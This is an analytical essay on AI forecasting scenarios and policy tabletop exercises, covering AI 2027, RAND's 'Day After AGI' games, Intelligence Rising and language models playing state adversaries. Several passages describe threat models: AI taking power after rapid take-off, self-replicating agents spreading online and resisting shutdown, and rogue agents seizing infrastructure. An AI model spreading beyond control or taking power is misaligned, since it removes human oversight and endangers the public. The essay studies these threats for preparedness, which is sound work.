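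Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a range of futures. They prioritized detail instead, which meant including specifics they thought unlikely. Lifland recalled on AXRP that they gave the AI in the story a specific goal even though they thought that exact goal had only about a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. They were also much less confident about events after 2026, when AI begins to speed up its own development. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, so a year's events might take ten weeks or five years.

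Choosing the most likely event at every step also makes the story too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. Lifland thought the story probably contained too few such surprises, but each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

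The second ending was first meant to show humanity succeeding by gaining a long pause to make AI safe, but the writers could not make the politics believable. In the published version, OpenBrain gains only a few months, and the new safety methods happen to work. Failing to write a convincing path to success is useful evidence about where the obstacles are, though it may also reflect the limits of the writers' imagination.

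### Working backwards from a good future

Backcasting avoids part of this problem by starting from a given future, so people only have to work out how it could come about. People who reason forwards face more branches with each step and tend to stay close to the present.

In June 2024, Lempert and colleagues ran a RAND workshop that combined backcasting with history. The participants, who included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, split into two groups. Each group had a description of a world that had flourished with AI by 2045. In "Rising Choir", an open-source AI tool lets billions of people take part in public decisions. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony.

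Each group imagined it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how things had turned out so well. The organisers asked which actions between 2025 and 2030 had been decisive, what followed, and which surprises had helped or hindered. A journalist then interviewed a member of each group about the imagined book. Over lunch the participants heard about earlier upheavals: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied electricity and other new technologies, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century. In the afternoon they revised their routes to the good outcome.

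In the morning, both groups had spent much of their time criticising the scenarios. One objected to the assumption that the world economy would grow twentyfold by 2045, which would require growth of about 15 per cent a year for 21 years. The afternoon discussions were broader. One group considered how to rebuild institutions designed in the twentieth century, and the other considered how regulators with little technical expertise could keep up. Lempert and colleagues attribute this shift to the historical cases, but it may also have helped that the groups were on their second attempt and had already voiced their objections. The organisers did no formal evaluation, and they suggest that later workshops give the historical cases to only some groups.

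The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The story has a similar starting point and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Readers can examine the sequence of steps, and one soon objected that it omits an option with strong political appeal, a US government takeover of the AI companies.

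### Describing a capability that nobody has built

Whichever method they choose, writers have to say what the new AI can do, for example by naming tasks it performs. The Centre defines useful agents as those that reliably complete tasks of more than five steps and match humans on tests of computer use. This is concrete, but "reliably" and "step" are both open to interpretation. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes 77 per cent of five-step tasks and 60 per cent of ten-step ones. METR's time horizon avoids counting steps and instead measures tasks by how long they take people. According to Understanding AI (2026), the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A scenario writer can extend that trend, but nobody knows which time horizon would let AI replace programmers.

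Scenario designers can also define a capability by its effect, as the Centre does with AI that speeds up AI research threefold. *AI 2027* uses a similar measure, the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as in three weeks without it. The two definitions may differ, because the multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates to be about half of AI progress, and leaves out growth in computing power. If algorithms improve three times as fast and computing power grows at its old rate, total progress is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2 times as fast. For total progress to triple, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast.

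AI's effects on research are also hard to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Estimates of coding uplift range from 1.04 to 4 times, so one observer could say that AI has tripled the pace of coding and another that it has hardly changed it. The Centre's definition also counts AI that could triple the speed of research but that nobody has put to use, and such AI would have no effect to measure.

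Finally, a writer can stipulate that a capability exists. RAND does so with AGI, and the Centre does so with scalable alignment, a method that works even when humans can no longer judge the AI's output. People inside the scenario therefore could not check that output to confirm that the method had worked. Similarly, in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company's AI shares human goals, but the company is not sure that it does. Stipulation lets people explore what follows from a capability without arguing about how it came about. But a ministry cannot write a plan that begins "if the AI is aligned" unless it also names something its officials could observe to check this.

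A blogger who writes as Forecasting AI Futures proposes marking which parts of a scenario rest on evidence and which are guesses. The blogger estimated a 70 per cent probability that self-replicating AI will spread across the internet before 2030, but did not know whether it would barely matter or cause trillions of dollars in damage. The 70 per cent mostly reflects chance, while the uncertainty about damage comes from not knowing how easily such agents could get money or how hard they would be to shut down. For the ministry's scenario of a spreading agent, those two questions are good candidates for research.

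### Contested theories and familiar stories

An exclusion rule can rest on an unstated theory that many people would dispute. The Centre rules out a US–China rivalry without automated AI research, and this depends on a claim about why governments compete. Without this rule, 252 combinations would survive instead of 210. The claim has some merit, because governments have less reason to spend tens of billions on outpacing each other if a technology brings only modest gains.

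But governments act on what they expect, and they can race towards a technology that never arrives. In *AI 2027*, China's leader starts nationalising the country's AI research in mid-2026, when AI has made American algorithmic progress only 50 per cent faster, far below the Centre's threefold threshold. Lifland and colleagues, who say they are not experts on China, report that this did not seem to have happened by August 2026. That fits the Centre's theory but doesn't establish it. The missing scenarios, in which governments race because of a mistaken belief, matter for policy because such a race may be the easiest kind to stop, and a ministry preparing for negotiations would want to test its proposals against one. The Centre could have kept its rule and published one short scenario as an exception.

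Writers also tend towards stories they already know. RAND's participants sketched relatively familiar routes until they had heard the historical cases, and Lifland's team held back on surprises. The groups that write AI scenarios also influence one another. The Centre took early cues from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and used the computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its outside experts, and its staff belonged to an informal network in which scenario writers criticise one another's drafts. This probably improved each scenario, but it also means that the Centre's set and *AI 2027* are not independent judgements when both include a rapid take-off that ends with AI taking power.

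### How quickly a set ages

The British government drew up its first set of scenarios in 2023, published it in 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The Government Office for Science explains that AI capabilities, investment and adoption had increased significantly and that geopolitics had shifted dramatically. The Centre stopped updating its own scenarios in April 2025, three months before publication. Its team had to account for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models during the last rounds of review, without structured comments from outside experts.

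A long narrative is harder to keep up to date than a table of assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI capability moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Moving the date would have meant rewriting most of the events, whereas the team could adjust its computing power figures with little effort.

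The Centre's measure of automated AI research shows how fast a baseline can go out of date. The measure uses RE-Bench, where a strong reference solution scores 1. The Centre's baseline was 0.75, the best result of 2024, and it expected scores to level off before about 1.7. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page instead counts each attempt at the test's seven tasks as a success or a failure. On that page, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scores 0.97, while its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, scores 0.62.

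The two scales differ, so the scores of 0.75 and 0.97 can't be compared directly. A success rate doesn't show by how much a model beat the reference solution, and the Centre's scale may still have room for higher scores. But a test that a model passes 97 per cent of the time can hardly register further progress, and stronger models have followed. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from a different measure, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research on tasks with checkable answers.

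The Plateau scenario is also out of date. In it, progress had largely levelled off by late 2026, but METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. AI progress could still stall, but a ministry using the scenario would have to move the stall to a later date and explain why it followed such rapid progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland learn from how a scenario ages. They write a detailed course of events, wait, check whether the world is roughly on track, and adjust their forecasts to match how fast it is moving. In their first check, AI had scored 74.5 per cent on a test of fixing software problems by mid-2025, against a predicted 85. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, instead of the assumed three to nine. This check requires dated, measurable claims, which most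 scenario sets don't contain. A team that publishes a set could at least attach a date to each assumption and say which observation would make it rewrite the scenario.

### Drafting scenarios with AI

Language models might make such rewriting faster. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Unum and Fazer, a Finnish food company, used them in 2024 and 2025. Staff at each firm identified the assumptions in their ghost scenario and debated them in workshops. The models then found sources, suggested arguments for and against each assumption, and turned workshop notes into narratives and short videos. Unum began in January 2025 and presented its scenarios to executives in March. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time to produce the narratives and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum.

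The evidence on the scenarios' quality is limited. Both firms judged them good enough to show to senior management, but nobody compared them with scenarios that people had written unaided. Two of the four authors work for the firms, one at each. Fazer did ask outside experts to review the scenario descriptions, and Unum's staff checked the original documents instead of relying on the model's account of them.

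One of Fazer's prompts asked the model to make a description "more captivating". That may help managers remember a scenario, but it also encourages vivid details, which make a story more believable but less probable. Models trained on published scenarios may also reproduce familiar ones. Fazer partly guarded against this by asking the model, in a second prompt, why the future it had described might not be plausible.

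RAND's organisers also used ChatGPT to edit "Rising Choir" and Claude to edit "The Singularis". Participants found many weak assumptions in both, but the workshop could not show whether the chatbots had introduced them. To test this properly, researchers could give the same workshop notes to human writers and to a model, then ask outside judges, without telling them who wrote which story, how plausible the stories are and how much they differ from one another.

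Such a test would still not measure what people learn by writing scenarios. *AI 2027* describes the writing as valuable partly because it made the team notice questions they had overlooked, and Shell's planners learned much from their unusable first set. Teams that have a model do the drafting may get an acceptable text in half the time but understand their subject less well. Neither Fazer nor Unum measured whether this happens.

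## Playing a scenario: tabletop exercises and games

People can also learn from a scenario by playing it, even if somebody else wrote it. In an exercise about a cyberattack, players have to recommend a response before anyone knows who was behind it, and then find out whether the recommendation was a mistake, while someone reading the same story only has to turn the page to learn who did it. Players also take roles with different duties, so the player representing the treasury has a reason to object when the player representing defence wants to cut the power. An author working alone can write both sides of that argument, but usually knows in advance which one should win.

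Players also make moves that the scenario's author never considered. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran wargames at RAND, argued that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, however careful their analysis. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong cites Schelling and says that a good game leads people to new insights. Wong also describes players who have to divide their resources while "living adversaries" devise their own strategies.

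### Two hours on the Principals Committee

No one plays the adversary in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Players usually act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose a crisis format because they doubt that Washington will deal with AGI mainly through policies it adopts beforehand. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents, so they want officials to have thought about such incidents before one happens.

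A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their departments, but they don't have to imitate real office-holders. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, they ask questions, and they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. Then they recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendation. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

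The scenarios take place 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world like today's unless the script specifies otherwise. This saves time explaining a new world and keeps attention on weaknesses that exist now. It also leaves out any new defences that AI might provide by then. In the scenario described below, which RAND began running in spring 2025, the attack happens even sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026.

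Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts sort the notes from all runs into three lists. "Key issues" are the judgements on which the players' advice depended. "Capabilities" are tools the players wished they had. "Playbooks" are response plans that somebody should write and test before a crisis. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied, so some items are inferences rather than the players' requests.

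### A cyberattack with no known culprit

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot identify the attacker. All four groups that played the scenario argued about who was responsible, because their advice depended on the answer.

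| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help in closing down networks. The players therefore wanted the government to be able to trace AI-enabled attacks much faster. They also looked for "no-regret options", steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. The name is a little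 generous, because isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised would have some downside, but the steps do avoid the choice between confronting China and working with it.

The players also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards more aggressive measures, including preventive ones that would themselves be disruptive. A government in this position would be most inclined to act forcefully when it knew least about whom to act against.

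In the second turn, a week later, investigators trace the attack to the spreading AI agents, which have begun to take control of factories and do not communicate. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted to open a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis. This might have helped in the first turn too, since the Americans could have asked whether China was also under attack.

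All the groups made plans that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks this would depend on. That group's players asked for secure communications that would still work.

Two groups discussed how the public would react. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and might make the crisis worse. They agreed that the government should prepare its messages in advance, but never settled what to ask of the public.

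Many of the other requests were about shutting down connected machines. The players didn't know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable, or whether a selective shutdown was even possible. For lack of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights, and noted that the government would have to work with foreign manufacturers as well as American ones.

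Much of this can be resolved without further role-play. A ministry worried about agents spreading could ask the operators of its water and power systems which systems can run by hand, and for how long. The players' wish to understand the rogue agent's psychology is harder to satisfy, because the script gives the agents no motive.

### Other crises, similar requests

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

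The advice again depended on a judgement, but this time no investigation could settle it within a week. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about what counted as AGI, which affected how much time they thought they had. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, because both turns depended on claims the players could not verify.

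RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which China uses Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs to stir up unrest, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to respond in time because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage had become hard to tell apart. They thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. They also noticed that state and local officials might encounter the campaign first, without a clear way to reach federal agencies.

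RAND's European branch and its partners have used the method with governments outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so to act against the company, the players would have had to admit a failure of their own and damage a national asset. An outside author could easily have written that the cabinet withdraws the model, without noticing how reluctant its members would be to do so.

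In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The officials spent part of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine one, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They also could not independently evaluate FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

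Two larger reports from RAND each combine 26 sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers games on economic disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as people needed more public support. They feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer on competition with China, because adopting AI rapidly could worsen instability at home and adopting it more slowly could make the country lose its economic and geopolitical position.

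The recommendations include tracking the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, with a set level of job losses as the signpost that triggers it. They also include pilot schemes for shorter working weeks and universal basic income, which governments could run before a crisis, while there is still time to deliberate.

The second collection covers games from June 2025 to February 2026 in which society's institutions, its economy or its technical control over AI might collapse. It draws on five scenarios: "Cyber Surprise", "Remote Control", "Business and Civil Society", and two about energy, set in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. RAND groups what the players wanted by stage: preparations before such an event, the decisions likely to matter most once it begins, and playbooks for getting through it. Both reports include the "Business and Civil Society" scenario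 and their dates overlap, so they may count some of the same sessions, and there may be fewer than 52 separate games in all.

RAND's biological scenario led to a similar list of proposals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better early warning of biological threats and more counterintelligence.

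Across very different crises, players kept asking for governments that can assess AI systems themselves and for plans made in advance. Part of this agreement comes from the format, because analysts who listen for missing capabilities and plans will always find some, and no session was likely to end with the conclusion that the government was ready. Specific findings that the format did not prompt are more informative, such as the European officials' difficulty in acting against a company they had funded.

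### Games with rivals in the room

In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four rival teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each team tries to steer the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes games of four to five hours played with cards and dice. The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it fixed rules the following year. The *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge lists five versions for different audiences, including an online game and an educational board game.

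Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns in the 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators, who had overseen almost 200 hours of play, and grouped their answers into twelve patterns. In the games, companies generally end up in a race, telling governments that safety comes first while neglecting it internally. Teams align by country and steal one another's model weights and algorithms. Several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing side often uses military force to stop the other from deploying it. Governments react slowly. Damage to the chip supply slows AI progress without stopping it, and adds to instability. Good outcomes almost always require cooperation between teams that have strong reasons to compete.

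Players race partly because the designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race between governments and companies. The finding that several teams tend to finish together is more interesting, since the premise doesn't require it, but it still depends on how fast the rules let a trailing team catch up. The evidence is also limited to what three people remember about a game they run partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Their summary uses words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts. A record of the moves in each game would have let them report, for instance, how many of the 43 games ended in war.

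Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, told Axios that the outcome is very sensitive to who holds power in Washington. The facilitators also found that even American players are bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A mid-game election therefore changes one of the most important variables, and players portray the change poorly.

Play also changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. These changes don't show whether what they learned in 200 hours of play is true outside the game.

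RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between states. Players act as national leaders who must develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural pressures. Unlike a "Day After" session, which starts when something has already gone wrong, Tsunami covers the period in which governments decide how far and how fast to go, when many of the choices that lead to a crisis are made.

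The AI Futures Project used its tabletop exercises as material for a single story, *AI 2027*. A writer can use a surprising move from a game without claiming that it is typical. But the story includes only the moves its writers kept, so readers learn much less from it about how the players behaved than they would from a record of the sessions.

### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies have taken part in government exercises since at least June 2024, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Afterward, participants thought that a cyberattack on an AI system would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack.

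More recently, companies have been running their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. RAND's Robot Insurgency opens similarly, but the executives mostly asked how the public and politicians would react.

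The planners assumed that Democrats would gain seats in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can download many open-weight models. Curi found that the preparation consisted mainly of educating members of Congress. The executives did not expect regulation to pass before a disaster, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards.

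OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, but many people in the industry said they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies have good reasons to rehearse such events privately, since a list of their weak points would help attackers. But the secrecy prevents anyone from combining their exercises with the government's. RAND's players thought a response to rogue agents would depend on expertise held mostly by AI companies, and on quick cooperation with the firms that build and run the affected machines. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the companies had practised this with officials. Outsiders would have no way to know if the companies had planned thoroughly for public relations but poorly for the shutdown itself.

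### Language models as players

Human experts who can convincingly play a foreign government are scarce and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes an AI agent that plays China in a cyber conflict with the United States. The agent first disrupted private contractors that the US military relies on for transport. Then, while the US side was defending a wide range of targets, the agent attacked undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information that people use to make decisions.

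In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) reports a test in which experts judged a model's play. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University set 15 NATO defence attachés against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, and NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial operation or a military encroachment. The game had five turns that covered about 24 hours.

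The organisers told the model how much weight to give each Russian institution, with the Putin regime counting most. They also gave it a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Averaging can hide one high risk behind two low ones. To take invented figures, a move with risks of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same penalty of 0.4 as a move with a risk of 0.4 on each, although the first would very probably bring NATO retaliation.

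The model kept its pressure below the level of open conflict anyway. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil, staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to press on and others urged restraint. The model also invented a baseless but plausible-sounding legal justification for the Russian presence, and the attachés had to debate how to answer it.

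The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised much of this as Russian behaviour. Their main criticism was that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture, whereas the specialists said Russia swings between restraint and sudden force. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, with no apparent aim. It also described what its moves would achieve but not why it chose them over others, so the attachés found it hard to interpret Russian intentions, and interpreting intentions is a large part of any real crisis.

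Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. The penalty encouraged caution, and the prompt described Russia as a set of institutions but did not profile its leader. Rules that adjusted an institution's weight after NATO's moves changed it by only 0.1, too little to affect behaviour. A better prompt might therefore have produced a more convincing Russia, and so might a newer model, since current models are far more capable.

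The test also had no human team playing Russia, so it doesn't show whether the model was better or worse than the experts it might replace. For a fair comparison, organisers could run the same five turns with a model and with a team of Russia specialists, then give the transcripts to judges who did not know which was which. This would prevent judges from calling a player "too logical" because they knew it was a machine.

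### Choices that shape the result

| Exercise | Length of a session | Time covered | Who plays the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 2 hours | About a week | Nobody; the script fixes its actions |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 4 to 5 hours | Years | Rival teams |
| Arctic crisis (Wolfe) | 5 turns | About 24 hours | A language model |

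Scripted exercises and games against a live opponent suit different questions. RAND's fixed script keeps the groups' answers comparable, as in its nuclear exercises of the 1990s. But a group that isolated every suspect data centre is still told a week later that the agents have spread, and never learns whether the isolation would have worked. In a game with rules, the consequences follow from a team's own decisions. They also depend on numbers the designers chose, though, so a 50% chance of success on a dice roll is only the designers' rough estimate.

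The AI is the hardest role to fill. RAND's AI agents never speak, which avoids the problem but leaves the players guessing about the thinking of an AI that nobody is playing. A person playing the AI can respond to the other players but can't come up with the strategies beyond human ability that make advanced AI dangerous in many scenarios. A language model could play the role and might surprise everyone, but it would probably draw on stories about rogue AI in its training data, so its choices would be weak evidence of what a real system would do.

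Short sessions attract busier players. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that it "just doesn't work", though a version of about three hours exists. In the online version, people lose interest or answer their email. RAND keeps its sessions to two hours by leaving out the rules and rival teams, which lets it repeat a scenario often. Repetition helps when the aim is to collect ideas. If only one group in ten would think of a given point, the chance that it comes up at least once is 34 per cent over four sessions and 94 per cent over 26.

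The choice of players may matter most. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by its own AI specialists. These are sensible people to ask about an AI crisis, but many already took the subject seriously. The four Robot Insurgency groups also differed greatly.

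| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 33 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts, and nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. Only the fourth group resembled a real Principals Committee. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether the officials saw the crisis differently from the analysts. That comparison would be among the most useful findings from the sessions, and RAND could publish it without naming anyone.

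### What can be inferred from a game

A single session is enough to reveal a gap. If former deputy secretaries and serving officials cannot say who has the authority and the means to switch off a city's robots, then either no plan exists or the people who would need it do not know about it, and both problems are worth fixing. Sessions are also a good way to produce questions, such as how a cabinet would act against a company it had funded, and options, such as a back channel to China on rogue AI. A sound question or option is valuable even if only one participant thought of it.

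Claims about how common a view is need much more evidence. If the four Robot Insurgency groups had been a random sample of all the groups that might advise a president, and 47 per cent of such groups would raise an issue, all four would still raise it about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ = 0.049). Unanimity among four groups therefore shows only that about half of all groups, or more, would probably agree. Unanimity among 26 would increase that figure to about 89 per cent. RAND's groups were not a random sample, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

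RAND also made small edits to the script and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such edits are good practice for improving an exercise, but they make the runs harder to compare. If the organisers had added "isolate the data centres" to the list of options after the second run, for example, later groups that recommended it would not have reached the idea independently. Organisers could avoid this problem by testing a script on a trial group and then keeping it fixed, or by publishing each version with its results.

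Analysts also use judgement when they interpret the notes. In the economic games, a RAND-internal AI tool synthesised the notes and people then reviewed its summary. Such a tool may well handle 26 sets of notes more consistently than a tired analyst. It might also give recurring points more weight than a remark made once, though a single remark can be useful, as when only one group doubted the telephone network. Reviewers could check for this by listing the points that only one group raised and counting how many the summary kept.

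More sessions would not help establish how likely the crisis is or which policy is best. The attack happens in every run because the script requires it, so 400 runs would provide no more evidence of its probability than four. When the second turn is fixed, no recommendation succeeds or fails, so the sessions can show which responses people prefer but not which ones work.

RAND accepts the first of these limits. Girven, writing for the team that runs the exercises, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and says that the exercises identify decisions, capabilities and playbooks that might be needed. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a scenario is improbable, because preparation, like a fire drill, is useful even if the event never happens. When Girven wrote, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with about 13 players per run and more than 1,400 player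 hours in total.

This answer is weaker on policy. Girven also hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, and Smith and colleagues hope to judge which policies are best by running one scenario enough times. Both aims require a standard for good decisions that comes from outside the game, because players could decide quickly, agree with each other and still be wrong.

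Smith and colleagues' plans for later sessions are more promising. They may let players trace the attack quickly, or harden the infrastructure in the script, to see whether this helps the group. They may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. The main finding of the Robot Insurgency sessions would be easy to test this way. RAND could tell half of its groups at the start who was behind the attack and not tell the others. If attribution matters as much as the players believed, the informed groups should agree on a response sooner, and those told that an AI agent was responsible should be less likely to recommend moving forces against China.

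## What exercises do to people's judgement

A test like that could show whether knowing the culprit changes what players recommend, but not whether playing made them better judges. That depends on whether one measures confidence (how sure people are of their views), accuracy (how closely their probabilities match what later happens) or the quality of a choice (how well the chosen option does in the futures that might occur). An exercise can change one of these without changing the others. For example, if it raises an official's estimate of the chance of losing control from 5 to 20 per cent, the estimate may become more or less accurate, but safeguards are still the ministry's best choice.

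### Detail and imagination

Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes people think it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

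Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. The invasion provides a reason for the break in relations, and the analysts seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how many possible futures it covered. Scenario writers work hard to supply such reasons.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues later found that the effect can reverse. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who imagined familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine vague or unfamiliar symptoms thought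 it less likely. An exercise about a strange kind of AI could therefore lower people's estimates of how likely the events are if they find them hard to picture, although a good script and a skilled facilitator are meant to make that easier.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, because clients have to imagine more ways the future could go. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years, tested whether the exercises improved experts' judgement. He had experts do them for the Japanese economy and for the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of Quebec's referendum on secession, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

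Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that when Tetlock asked experts a simple question about Canada, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into many combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for a probability for each, the total rose to 1.58 on average.

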